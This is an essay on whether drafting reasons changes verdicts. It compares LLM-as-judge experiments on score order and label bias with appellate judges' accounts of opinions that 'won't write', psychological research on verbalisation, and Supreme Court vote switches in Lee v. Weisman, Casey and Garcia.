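# Whether drafting reasons changes the verdict in judges and language models

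## Deciding, justifying and the order in which they happen

Appellate judges, who review the rulings of lower courts, usually publish written reasons with their decisions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give reasons for their rulings, and developers widely use these models to grade answers and compare the output of other models. People have long asked whether writing reasons can change a judge's decision or only records one the judge has already made. The same question applies to language models.

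In November 1991 the US Supreme Court heard *Lee v. Weisman*, a case about prayers led by clergy at public school graduations. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted with four colleagues to allow the prayers and began writing the majority's opinion. The following March he told Justice Harry Blackmun in a memo that his draft, once written, "looked quite wrong", and that he had rewritten it in favour of the student who objected. His switch produced a five-justice majority against the prayers. *Justice's Papers Reveal Surprises On Key Education Cases* (Walsh, 2004) describes the memo, which was among Blackmun's private papers.

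Something similar can happen when a language model writes its reasons and its score in a different order. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were much the same. That is a large difference for a change that adds no information about the dialogues. However, these models are old, and a later version of GPT-4 in the same experiment did not follow the pattern.

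### How an appellate court reaches a judgment

An appeal starts from written arguments and the record of what happened in the lower court. Lawyers for each side then usually argue the case aloud. At the US Supreme Court, the nine justices next meet in private, in what they call the conference, and each casts a tentative "conference vote". If the chief justice is in the majority, he or she chooses who will write the opinion; otherwise, the most senior justice in the majority does. The author circulates a draft. The other justices may join it, ask for changes or write separately, and they may change sides until the Court announces its judgment. A change of sides between the conference vote and the published decision is called a vote switch.

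*Lee v. Weisman* illustrates most of this process. Chief Justice William Rehnquist had voted with Kennedy and assigned him the opinion. When Kennedy switched sides, Blackmun became the senior justice in the majority and gained the power to assign the opinion. Walsh recounts that one of Blackmun's clerks advised him to leave it with Kennedy, though the clerk complained that it was long and said little. Blackmun did so, and three more justices signed it. According to Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004), the justices exchanged further ideas before the opinion came out on 24 June 1992.

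So the Court's procedure puts the verdict before the reasons, but only provisionally. The justice writing the opinion has weeks or months to discover that it "won't write", as judges put it, and must produce a text that at least four colleagues will sign. This matters for the comparison with models, which in the simplest set-up have no such time to reconsider and need no one else's agreement.

### What a model judge does

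A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or decide. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes a model that receives the item to assess, the criteria, a mode of evaluation and sometimes a reference answer. The mode may be pointwise (one item at a time), pairwise (which of two is better) or listwise (a ranking of several). The model can return a result, an explanation of it, and feedback on how to improve the item. Pointwise and pairwise results can conflict. For example, a model may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

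*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a model judge checks a response against each item on a list of criteria, and developers combine its true-or-false verdicts into a numerical reward for training another model. The other model then learns from any errors in the verdicts.

A language model produces its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and the software picks one. Call the case *x*, the reasons *r* and the verdict *v*. With the reasons first, the probability of a given output is

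P(*r* | *x*) × P(*v* | *x*, *r*),

so the verdict depends on the reasons already on the page. With the verdict first, it is

P(*v* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *v*),

and the verdict cannot depend on reasons that do not yet exist, whereas the reasons can depend on the verdict. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this explains their gap. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gives the matching intuition for the verdict-first order: once the model has locked in a score, it will probably write an explanation to fit. That would be rationalisation, the building of a justification for a verdict already settled on other grounds.

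Probability theory alone does not predict any gap. If the two products described the same joint distribution over reasons and verdicts, each verdict would be as frequent in one order as in the other. But the two orders require different prompts, and a model's responses to them are not guaranteed to fit a single joint distribution, so this has to be measured for each model.

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards its answer. Many current models write a long one before the reply that the user sees, so a reply that opens with a score may still come after pages of reasoning. Researchers who want a true verdict-first condition have to switch that reasoning off, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did with the Qwen3 models they tested in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. Even then, some of their small model judges occasionally began with the letter of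 one response and ended by choosing the other. This resembles a judge switching his vote, but Kennedy could throw away his first draft, while a model generating text in this way has to continue from text that still includes its first letter.

### Discovery and justification

Legal philosophers separate how a judge reaches a result (discovery) from how the judge shows that it is right (justification). Wasserstrom (1961) gave the distinction its first extended treatment in law in *The judicial decision*. He was responding to a dispute between formalists and American legal realists. Formalists held that judges deduce results from legal rules. The realists replied that judges often start with a hunch and find the rules afterwards, which made the deductions in published opinions look like a pretence.

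Wasserstrom accepted that nearly all opinions read as deductions however the judge reached the decision. He denied that this was a fault, because he thought the purpose of an opinion is to justify the ruling in law. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, illustrates the argument with a judge who suddenly sees the answer to a case while gazing at a sunset. An opinion describing the sunset would accurately report how the judge reached the answer, but the losing party could not learn from it whether the law supports the ruling.

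He did allow one connection between the two processes. Judges may have good reason to adopt a method of discovery if it yields more justifiable conclusions than other methods do. Sunsets would do badly on that test over many cases. Drafting the reasons before settling the result might do well, and evidence can support or undermine that claim.

In *Legal Reasoning* and a later essay, Golding developed the point by comparing law with science. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by the fire and saw the flames twist like snakes. The story explains where the hypothesis came from, but a chemist needs experiments to have grounds for believing it. Golding argued that a judicial opinion tests a proposed result as an experiment tests a hypothesis, and that the result passes if the judge can infer it from correct propositions of law. He called the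 reasons why a judge arrived at a result "explanatory" and the reasons that support it "justifying". He thought it unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons in the opinion, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable.

For both judges and models, a verdict's operative causes are whatever in fact produced it, including hunches, sympathies and biases. Its stated reasons are those given in the written justification. The same consideration can be both, and in an honest and self-aware judge it often will be.

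The comparison with experiments is weak in one respect, because a judge both proposes the result and writes the test, while a chemist does not control what benzene does in the flask. How hard the test is to pass depends on how tightly the law binds. Oldfather's first objection is that law is often unsettled, with conflicting lines of authority, and the realists showed that even settled rules leave room to manoeuvre. If a competent judge could write an acceptable opinion for either side, then writing one is weak evidence for the side it supports. Hidden causes also do a separate harm, since a trial judge who follows published doctrine exactly may still be reversed because the higher court acts on a preference that none of its opinions mentions.

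Oldfather's second objection is to the distinction between deciding and justifying. Wasserstrom and Golding treat the decision as the choice of a winner, which may be all the parties care about, but everyone else needs to know the legal ground. An injured plaintiff might lose because the defendant was not careless, or because the plaintiff's own carelessness (contributory negligence) bars the claim. The defendant wins either way, but the two rulings have different consequences for future cases. Oldfather concludes that "the decision is not complete until the justification is complete". He pictures a judge who starts with a broad result, narrows it to a ground and refines the ground in words, with the writing feeding back at every stage. This feedback sometimes changes the winner, but more often it changes the rationale and the phrasing.

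He makes an exception for easy cases. If, under the law, a plaintiff's carelessness clearly does not bar recovery, and the trial judge told the jury that it does, the appellate judges know the answer before anyone starts drafting.

The objection is right about precedent, but it relies on a broader meaning of "decision" that includes the grounds. Whether drafting changes the outcome remains a separate question, since a judge can choose a winner first and keep to that choice however the grounds change. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing courts with models, so "verdict" here means only the outcome, whether that is who wins, which answer is better or what score it gets. A new ground for the same winner changes only the stated reasons. This definition leaves out much of what drafting does to the law. It leaves out less for a model judge whose scores go straight into training, since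 nobody needs to read the explanation. The wording matters again when the model's feedback guides a revision of the item, as in some of the systems that Li and colleagues survey.

### Three questions in one case

People who say that writing disciplines a decision may mean that it changes the verdict, that it improves the verdict, or that it makes the stated reasons the ones that led to the verdict. An invented case shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

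A tenant sues to recover a deposit. The lease required notice in writing, the tenant gave notice by email, and the landlord kept the money. The judge is first inclined to rule for the landlord because the tenant struck her as careless. While drafting, she looks for authority that an email is not "writing" and finds a statute providing that it is. She rules for the tenant instead and cites the statute. Drafting has changed the verdict and improved it, and the reason she gives is the one that changed her mind.

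Now suppose the legislature repealed the statute last year and the judge missed the repeal. Without the statute, the landlord should win. Drafting still changed her verdict, and the statute was still her reason for changing it, but she replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

In another version of the case, the statute is again in force, but the judge has a different motive. As she drafts, she rereads the tenant's letters and switches her verdict out of pity for him. She finds the statute afterwards and cites it as her only ground. The verdict has changed for the better, as it did in the first version, but the stated reasons did not produce the change. Her opinion could match the first one word for word, so a reader could not tell from the text that her motive was different.

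Or the judge may have favoured the tenant out of pity from the start, found the statute while drafting and written the same opinion. In that case, writing did not change her verdict, and the reasons she stated did not cause it. But if she had found no statute to cite, she might have had to rule against the tenant. This use of justification is called screening, because it serves as a test that some verdicts fail, whatever caused them.

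To learn whether writing changes verdicts, one has to compare verdicts reached with and without it. Kennedy's memo is suggestive, but he wrote it more than four months after the argument, he may have had doubts all along, and his account of what changed his mind is itself a stated reason. Researchers can't rerun the spring of 1992 without the draft, but they can rerun a model. They need to do so many times, because its output varies between runs on the same prompt. Chen and colleagues ran each set of dialogues ten times per model and format.

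Their experiment deliberately did not compare the scores with human ratings or any other standard of correctness, so it cannot show whether 5.34 or 3.26 was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models as their standard, and by that measure the verdict-first order was the most accurate in five of eight settings. Labels from other models are imperfect, but the result is enough to rule out the assumption that a verdict reached after reasons must be better. For judges, there is usually no standard to check the verdict against. Oldfather, drawing on psychological research from outside the law, thinks that writing mostly helps or does no harm, but that it may worsen decisions that rest on a feel for complicated facts that is hard to put into words.

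Finding the operative causes means changing a suspected cause and holding the rest still. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, show a model judge two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older extraction method, and vary only the labels that tell it which is which. The labels are absent, correct or swapped, and in a further condition the researchers attach an impressive but uninformative badge. A judge that ignores such cues satisfies

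P(ranking | texts, cue) = P(ranking | texts).

If the ranking follows the label while the explanation is about accuracy and fluency, then the explanation omits a cause of the ranking. The explanation can also shift towards the label when the ranking does not change, so Tapwal and colleagues measure the two effects separately.

The same method works on legal disputes. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Going first is not a legal reason to win, so an explanation limited to law and facts would not mention the effect of order. Experimenters can approximate this method with human judges by giving randomly chosen groups case files that differ in a single detail, since they cannot erase a judge's memory of a case and present it again.

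## Judges' reports of opinions that "won't write"

In *The Ways of a Judge* (1980), Frank Coffin, a US federal appeals judge, treated writing an opinion as a constraint on the judge. Alvin Rubin, a judge on another federal appeals court, reviewed the book a year later and thought most judges had been through an experience Coffin describes. In the passage, which Oldfather quotes, the judges read the briefs (each side's written arguments), study the record and decide whether to affirm or reverse the lower court. They then start the opinion and find that "it won't write", which Rubin explains as jargon for being unable to reach the result they want "in acceptable professional form".

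Rubin is talking about which side wins, since affirming or reversing decides that. But he does not say how often drafts fail or what the judges do next. A judge whose draft fails might rule for the other side, find other reasons for the same result, or publish a weak opinion.

Thomas Baker, a law professor who studied the federal appeals courts, wrote in 1993 that everyone familiar with appeals has heard that an opinion "won't write". He took it to mean that a tentative vote will not survive reading the record, researching the law and drafting the opinion. This too concerns a change in which side wins. However, Baker groups drafting with reading and research, so his account does not isolate the effect of writing.

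The most direct statement from a judge is in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (Wald, 1995). Patricia Wald, who had then sat on the federal appeals court in Washington for sixteen years, called it "not so unusual" for a judge to alter or even switch "an originally intended rationale or result" partway through because "it just won't write". She does not say whether the rationale or the result changes more often. She also thought drafting was a truer test of a result than the judges' vote, because the author is reminded with every keystroke that she will have to answer for the logic.

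Richard Posner, of the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote in the same issue of the University of Chicago Law Review (1995) that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may seem half-baked on paper. After thirty years as a judge, he called writing "a process of discovery" that often produces new ideas (*Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, 2013). He was discussing the quality of the reasoning in both remarks, and did not claim in either that writing changes which side wins.

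Some changes to opinions and votes during drafting come from bargaining between judges and have little to do with writing. A judge writing an appeals court opinion needs at least one other judge to join it, and Wald reports that most judges will give up the rationale they prefer to get that agreement. A judge who was going to dissent may even accept a result she dislikes if the opinion's author drops a rationale she dislikes more.

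### How drafting could change a judge's mind

The simplest explanation is that the authorities do not support the result. A judge might remember a precedent as favouring the employer, then open it to find the page to cite and discover that the decision depended on a clause missing from the contract before her. She will discover this only if she checks. Posner advises judges to read the relevant part of everything their opinions cite, and he complains of opinions with strings of citations that, if read, would not support the decision. A judge can also discover the problem by reading the authorities before drafting anything. According to *A judge's role*, a review of Coffin's book, Coffin gradually came to see that he could not respectably ignore an old case that ran against his own views.

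Writing helps more when the problem is a gap in the argument. Suppose a judge is sure that a dismissed worker sued too late. To say so in an opinion, she has to state when the time limit began to run, and she finds that she never settled this point, which was easy to miss while the argument was in her head. Oldfather notes that readers don't have to hold a text in memory, which leaves them more effort for judging it. Ehrenberg (2004) similarly claims in *Embracing the Writing-Centered Legal Process* that writing lets people find ambiguities and inconsistencies in their own reasoning.

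The writer can also read the draft as a critic would. Posner suggested in 1995 that written arguments encourage some detachment, because a writer looking over the page starts to wonder how an audience would react. In *Judging in the Quiet of the Storm* (1993), Abrahamson, writing as a justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, mentions the respect of colleagues, review by higher courts, and criticism from scholars, legislators and the press. If thinking about these readers is what changes judges' minds, the effect should shrink when few people will read the opinion. Wald thought it did, because a judge who has a few hours to explain a settled result, in an opinion that no later court may cite, has little reason to look back or doubt herself.

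Ronald Kellogg offers another explanation, from psychology, in *The Psychology of Writing* (1994). He says writers have to turn a private meaning, which is clear to them even when it is half formed, into words that strangers can follow. Unlike speakers, they can't use tone and gesture or see when someone is lost. Kellogg thinks the struggle to find the words leads to further ideas, so people nearly always think at least slightly differently about a subject after writing about it.

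Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), add that this depends on the kind of writing. In what they call knowledge telling, the writer retrieves what she already knows about a topic, checks that it is relevant and puts it into sentences. In knowledge transforming, which is harder, she works out what she believes about the subject and how to get it across to readers at the same time. A difficulty with one can expose a difficulty with the other. For example, a judge may plan to write that a company had "control" over a contractor, and decide that readers will need a definition. When she tries to write one, she finds that she has been using the word in two senses, and that the company had control only in the sense that the law ignores, so she has to reconsider who should win.

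Bereiter and Scardamalia regard the two kinds of writing as ends of a continuum, and a judge may do both in one opinion. Oldfather uses the distinction to explain why drafting changes nothing in easy cases. For example, a convicted defendant may argue on appeal only that the jury should not have believed the main witness. The law leaves that question to juries, so the judge who writes the opinion is only reporting what she knew before she started writing.

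Oldfather's objection about unsettled law limits all of these explanations, and it may apply often, since Posner thinks a mainstream judge could defend either outcome in a substantial fraction of the civil appeals argued before his court. Abrahamson describes one such case from 1982. A sixteen-year-old sped to get away from a car that was following him erratically, which turned out to be an unmarked police car. The speeding statute mentioned no defences. Abrahamson reviews the earlier law, the history of the defences, custom and public policy, and finds strong considerations on both sides. Her court unanimously allowed a defence where an officer's conduct caused the speeding and the driver reasonably believed that speeding was the only way to prevent injury. A judge who cared more about processing traffic cases quickly could probably have written an acceptable opinion against the driver.

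### Oldfather's case that writing can make decisions worse

Judges who use the phrase generally assume that the second result was better than the first. Oldfather questions that assumption, drawing on experiments in which psychologists asked people to put their thinking into words and then checked their answers. He agrees that putting thoughts into words often helps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In two studies from the 1980s, people who talked their way through the puzzle did better than people who worked in silence. Winston Sieck and Frank Yates (1997) had people write out their thoughts before making choices prone to framing effects, in which the wording of a problem sways the answer even though the substance is the same. Writing reduced the effect in all three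 experiments.

The first evidence of harm comes from a 1990 study of face recognition, in which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those who described him were worse at picking him out of a line-up. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. His explanation was that people can describe a nose or a chin but not how the features fit together, and that describing a face draws their attention to the parts they can describe.

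In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues replicated this finding by combining results from more than twenty laboratories, although the size of the effect depended on timing. Correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description some time after the film and just before the line-up, and by about 4 points when they wrote it straight after the film and saw the line-up later.

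Schooler and other colleagues found a similar effect with riddles. In one, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The solution is that he unravels the rope lengthwise. People asked to write down their thoughts partway through, or to think aloud, solved fewer of these riddles, but their performance on logic problems did not change. Later evidence suggests that verbalising does not generally harm performance. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies comparing people who spoke as they worked with people who did not. Thinking aloud made almost no difference on average, and describing or explaining one's thinking improved performance. Riddles may still be an exception, because these results are averages over many tasks.

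The experiments on analogy matter more for law, because judges who follow precedent spend much of their time deciding whether two cases are alike in ways that matter. Sean Lane and Schooler (2004) asked people to match stories that shared an underlying structure. Those who thought aloud were more likely to be drawn to surface similarities. Sieck and colleagues (1999) found much the same when people justified their judgments in writing. In law, the equivalent would be a judge who groups two cases together because both involve dogs, and misses a case about a leaking reservoir that raises the same question of responsibility. But Schooler co-wrote both studies, so they do not confirm each other independently, and the participants were not lawyers with years of practice at looking past surface similarities.

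Timothy Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. The same happened when students chose between college courses. Rosalind Tordesillas and Shelly Chaiken (1999) ran a modified version of the course experiment and concluded that introspection does harm when it draws attention away from the most relevant information. Oldfather cites related work suggesting that introspection is less likely to mislead people who know a subject well.

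He also relies on the "unconscious thought theory" of Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren (2006). They argued that conscious thought is good at following rules but handles complicated choices badly because it can hold only about seven items at once. They advised people to absorb the facts carefully, then turn to something else while the mind works on them unconsciously. In the usual experiment, people read a long list of facts about several cars or flats. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes while others do an unrelated puzzle. The theory predicts that the distracted group will choose better.

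Later evidence has not supported this part of the argument. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment with 399 people under conditions chosen to favour the effect, and found no advantage for the distracted group. When they pooled the earlier experiments, the advantage appeared only in studies too small to measure it reliably. Oldfather had warned that the theory was at an early stage, and anyone making his argument today would do better to leave the theory out.

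He divides legal decisions into three groups. "Pure decision" covers easy cases, such as a defendant attacking a witness's credibility. "Positive justification" covers decisions that writing improves. "Negative justification" covers decisions that writing makes worse, which he expects where a judge has to weigh many facts that are hard to put into words. His examples include whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury far more than inform it, and whether fairness supports a temporary restraining order. He thinks these judgments are more like recognising a face than constructing a proof. A judge who tries to explain one in full may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to say. The decision then gets worse, the published reasons mislead later courts, and the judge becomes more confident.

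For such cases he suggests an opinion that lists the factors the judge considered without trying to say how much each one counted. That would give some assurance that the judge had done the work, but it would also be easier to write for a result the factors don't support. He adds that judges can't reliably sort cases in advance. A judge who thinks a case is easy may only discover that it's hard by trying to write the opinion, which is a reason to require opinions even in cases that seem not to need them. Precedent and public legitimacy may also justify writing an opinion even if doing so makes the decision in that case slightly worse.

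The step from faces to rulings on evidence is the weak point, because none of these experiments involved a judge or a legal question. Oldfather describes the research on written justification as "exceptionally thin" and doubts that it applies to questions about what the law should be, where observers have no agreed way to tell a better answer from a worse one. Still, his more modest conclusion holds up. For some kinds of judgment, there is reason to worry that a change of mind during writing was for the worse.

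### Drafts that harden a first view

Writing could also do harm by leaving a wrong verdict in place. Oldfather suggests that a writer may become committed to a line of reasoning once it is on the page and stop seeing alternatives. This is a conjecture, and none of the experiments he reviews tests it directly. It is still plausible, because a writer can put effort into repairing a bad argument that might otherwise have gone into exposing it.

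Posner gives reasons to expect judges in particular to write opinions that defend a decision they have already made. They vote soon after oral argument, and although the vote is officially tentative, he says it "carries a lot of momentum". A judge may stick to it to save face, even when colleagues have good arguments on the other side. Posner also thinks it natural for judges, as former advocates, to treat an opinion as a brief for the side they have already chosen, probably without realising it. On this account, a judge is like a language model that gives its score first and then writes an explanation to fit.

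Wald writes that a judge would ideally start drafting with "a tentative tilt but not a permanent fix" and check every step on the way to a conclusion, but that in practice the judge shapes her material and picks her rhetoric to suit the result. Oldfather cites another of Wald's observations that helps explain how judges can do this. A single court may have two wordings of what is supposedly the same legal standard, one for when a party is going to win and one for when the party is going to lose. A judge who can choose between them can get past most difficulties in a draft.

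We can't tell from the testimony how much of the hardening comes from the vote and how much from the writing, because the judges who gave it had nearly always voted before they wrote. If the vote is responsible, judges could draft before they vote, or keep their votes private until someone has tried to write the opinion. If the writing is responsible, those changes would not help, and it might be better to have the judge draft an opinion for each side.

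### Judgments given aloud in England

English appeal judges historically gave most of their judgments orally, from the bench, as soon as the argument ended, according to Ehrenberg's account of practice up to 2004. Lawyers presented their cases mainly by speaking. The appeal courts had begun to require written submissions in advance only in the previous fifteen years or so, and these were summaries. In the American federal appeals courts, by contrast, each side files a long brief and then usually gets fifteen to thirty minutes to speak, and the judges take weeks or months to write the opinion.

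If drafting were essential to sound verdicts, English appeal courts should have made noticeably more mistakes than American ones. Their errors would be hard to compare, because the courts apply different laws to different disputes. Ehrenberg believes the American process produces better reasoned and more just decisions, but she draws on theories of writing from anthropology and composition studies. Oldfather is more cautious. He attributes the American habit of writing opinions largely to long distances and a shortage of trained barristers, and notes that the country might just as easily have ended up with transcripts of judges speaking.

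English judges did give reasons, so the comparison is between spoken and written reasons, not between deciding with reasons and deciding without them. An English judge could also test a view on the lawyers during long oral argument, and a barrister's objection may expose a gap as well as trying to write the opinion does. But he lacked the chance to fail in private. An American judge whose opinion won't write can put it aside and start again next week. A judge who discovers halfway through an oral judgment that his argument does not work has to mend it in front of the parties or stop and admit the problem, and he must be strongly tempted to press on.

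### What the testimony can support

The judges' reports are good evidence that the experience occurs, because judges who disagreed about much else describe it in the same words, and Wald, Rubin and Posner were talking about their own work. The reports are weaker evidence about why it occurs. A judge who remembers that a result would not write may, like Kennedy, have had doubts all along. Or a colleague or a case she read that week may have changed her mind, and she will tend to remember the change as happening when she gave up on the draft. Notes made at the time, such as Kennedy's memo, are less prone to errors of memory.

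The reports also overlap. Rubin was agreeing with Coffin, and Baker was reporting what everyone in the field had heard, so a long list of quotations may reflect the popularity of the phrase more than how often judges have had the experience. Most of the people quoted also have a stake in the matter. Posner wrote his own opinions and wanted other judges to stop leaving theirs to law clerks. Ehrenberg taught law students and argued that law schools should value writing instruction more. It is flattering for judges in general to believe that they keep their own power in check. Posner's remarks about momentum and saving face deserve extra weight because they count against the practice he recommends.

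Even judges with perfect memories and complete candour would leave out the cases they had no reason to mention. Suppose a court reaches 100 tentative results, of which 80 are right. Drafting then leads the judges to abandon five of the 20 wrong results and, mistakenly, one of the right ones, so they finish with 84 right. They have six stories about opinions that wouldn't write, and they will probably tell all six as successes, since a judge who has switched sides believes in the new result. They have no stories about the 15 wrong results whose opinions they drafted without trouble. If drafting had instead overturned five right results and one wrong one, the court would have finished with 76 right, and its judges would still have six stories that they would probably tell as successes.

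## Votes switched between conference and decision at the US Supreme Court

Many US Supreme Court justices wrote down how everyone voted in conference, and some of their notes survive. Researchers can compare the conference vote with the published one for every case in the notes, including some that are missing from judges' testimony. For a few cases, they also have the memos that the justices and their clerks wrote between the two votes.

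### Kennedy's two drafts in *Lee v. Weisman*

Two lower federal courts had ruled against the graduation prayers, and Kennedy voted at conference to overturn those rulings. Rehnquist, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Byron White voted the same way, forming an initial 5–4 majority. Kennedy worked on the majority's opinion for several months, The New York Times reported when Blackmun's papers opened in 2004.

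On 30 March 1992 Kennedy sent a memo to Blackmun, one of the four on the other side. Education Week printed several lines of it. Kennedy's new draft, which replaced the one that "looked quite wrong", ruled for the student on both middle school and high school ceremonies. He also tried to make peace with Blackmun, with whom he had exchanged harsh words in an earlier case about nativity scenes on public property. Kennedy now thought it "most important to write something that you and I" and the others on that side could join, and he promised to attend to Blackmun's criticisms.

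The next day one of Blackmun's clerks called the news "the greatest victory of the year". The published decision was again 5–4, and Kennedy was the only justice who had changed sides. His opinion relied on the pressure that a school ceremony puts on students, and held that a state may not require them to conform religiously in order to attend their own graduation. Scalia, dissenting, accused him of inventing the coercion test. Readers could not tell from either opinion that Kennedy had first written for the other side. That became public only twelve years later, as Education Week (2018) recalled when he retired.

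Kennedy's memo is good evidence about the order of events. By his own account, he had drafted an opinion for the school, judged the result wrong and drafted one for the student before he approached Blackmun, so a bargain with Blackmun does not explain the switch. However, he wrote the second draft with four particular colleagues in mind, so the reasons in it may differ from the ones that made him switch.

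Kennedy's letter is much weaker evidence about why the first draft looked wrong. The precedents may not have supported it, or the argument may have held together well enough but led somewhere he disliked once he saw it on paper. His doubts may also have come from talking to O'Connor or Souter, who were already on the student's side. He was writing to a colleague he had quarrelled with, on the day he changed sides, and blaming the draft was a tactful explanation because it implied no criticism of the four justices he was leaving.

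We can't tell whether drafting changed the verdict without knowing what Kennedy would have done if Rehnquist had assigned the opinion to Scalia. He might have signed Scalia's opinion without reconsidering his vote. But another case from the same term shows that he could leave a majority when someone else was writing its opinion.

### *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*

In *Casey*, Pennsylvania asked the Court to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had legalised abortion nationwide. Kennedy seemed likely to agree. Three years earlier, he had told his colleagues that *Roe* should be overruled, according to Lazarus (2004) in *The Real Story Behind the Release of Justice Blackmun's Papers and Tapes*. The Court heard the case in April 1992, and five justices, including Kennedy, voted in conference to uphold Pennsylvania's restrictions. According to CBS News' *Roe Almost Overturned In '92*,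 Rehnquist was already writing the majority opinion when Kennedy sent Blackmun a handwritten note asking to see him and promising "welcome news".

Kennedy, O'Connor and Souter had agreed to keep the core of *Roe* while letting states regulate abortion somewhat more. After meeting with Kennedy, Blackmun wrote "Roe sound" on a pink memo pad. Lazarus, a former clerk of Blackmun's, writes that O'Connor and Souter persuaded Kennedy, and that the three kept their work secret from the other justices until they were far into the writing.

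Kennedy gave his own version more than thirty years later in a memoir and an interview, which Totenberg (2025) reported for NPR in *Justice Anthony Kennedy talks about his new book, abortion and changing his mind*. He thought abortion was morally wrong, did a great deal of research, and briefly considered resigning because his beliefs conflicted so intensely with his reading of the Constitution. He eventually decided that the Constitution's protection of liberty covered the woman's choice. This is compatible with Lazarus's version, since colleagues could have persuaded him while he was also reading and worrying on his own. But neither version describes Kennedy trying and failing to write an opinion overruling *Roe*, a task that fell to Rehnquist.

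So within a few months the same justice left two five-justice majorities, one while he was drafting its opinion and the other while a colleague was drafting it. This makes it harder to attribute his switch in *Lee* to writing the draft. His conference votes may have been less firm than they looked.

*Casey* also shows how little we can learn from a vote about what changed. The Court struck down the rule that a married woman must notify her husband, but left the waiting period and parental notification in place. If "verdict" means who wins on each provision, much of the conference verdict survived, and the larger change was in the law the Court announced.

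### Blackmun's failed search for a test in *Garcia*

The fullest record of a justice being unable to write an opinion that supported his conference vote comes from Blackmun's files. In *Repairing the Irreparable* (2016), Louk uses the papers of several justices to reconstruct what happened in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*. The question was whether the city's transit authority had to follow federal rules on minimum wages and overtime. In 1976 the Court had decided 5–4, with Blackmun in the majority, that Congress could not impose such rules on a state's "traditional governmental functions". But the Court had never said clearly which functions those were, and in 1982 it had unanimously found that running the Long Island Rail Road was not one of them.

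When the justices met in March 1984, Chief Justice Warren Burger argued that the earlier case was different because it was about a "real railroad". Blackmun said he could go either way but had to draw a line somewhere, and he gave the transit authority its fifth vote. Burger assigned him the opinion, and Blackmun later guessed that this was because Burger liked to give opinions to the least persuaded member of the majority.

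Blackmun's clerk, Scott McIntosh, began looking for a test that lower courts could use to sort protected state functions from unprotected ones. On 8 May he sent Blackmun a memo explaining why he had not found one. The Court had tried a similar distinction when deciding which state activities were immune from federal tax, and had dropped it as unworkable in 1946. History could not settle the matter, because the Court had rejected a fixed historical view of state functions in the railroad case, and without history the word "traditional" meant very little. A test of which functions were "necessary" to a state would let federal judges decide what its government should do, and McIntosh thought federalism was supposed to leave that decision to the state's citizens. He advised Blackmun to change sides.

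On 11 June Blackmun told his colleagues that he could "find no principled way in which to affirm", that is, to rule for the transit authority. He enclosed a draft ruling against it. Lewis Powell, who had voted with him in March, wrote on his copy, "Wow! Case should have been reassigned."

In the new draft, Blackmun proposed to reinterpret the 1976 decision rather than overrule it, so that Congress could regulate the states as long as it placed the same burdens on private parties. Powell, O'Connor, Burger and Rehnquist wanted to hear the case again, and Powell and O'Connor suggested asking the lawyers whether the 1976 decision should stand. Louk thinks Powell may have been gambling that Blackmun would back down if he had to overrule it openly. Blackmun replied that the decision "just might end up being overruled", and in 1985 he wrote the opinion that overruled it. By June 1984 he had changed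 his mind about who should win, but the ground for the ruling was still changing months later.

Blackmun's switch is better evidence for the effect of drafting than Kennedy's memo, because we know why the drafting failed. The opinion needed a test. McIntosh tried the available ones and, a month before Blackmun switched, wrote down why each failed. Louk describes no bargaining with other justices during that month, and they learned of the change when Blackmun's memo arrived.

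There are still two reasons for caution about attributing the switch to drafting. Blackmun was close to undecided in March, so it would not have taken much to move him. He also learned of the difficulty from a clerk, McIntosh, who argued at length for the other side, so the switch might show how a persuasive assistant can sway a hesitant justice. Louk gives McIntosh a good deal of the credit. But McIntosh looked for a test only because Blackmun had an opinion to write, and that search revealed the problem. Drafting seems to have exposed the problem, and McIntosh's advocacy seems to have made sure that Blackmun acted on it.

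### Majorities lost after colleagues read the draft

A draft opinion can also lose the votes of other justices. Joan Biskupic reported for CNN in July 2024 that Samuel Alito had lost a 5–4 majority in a case about state laws restricting how social media companies filter content. Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson left his majority, and Elena Kagan ended up writing for six justices. According to The Independent, Barrett and Jackson changed their minds after Alito circulated a draft questioning whether the First Amendment protects any content moderation on these platforms.

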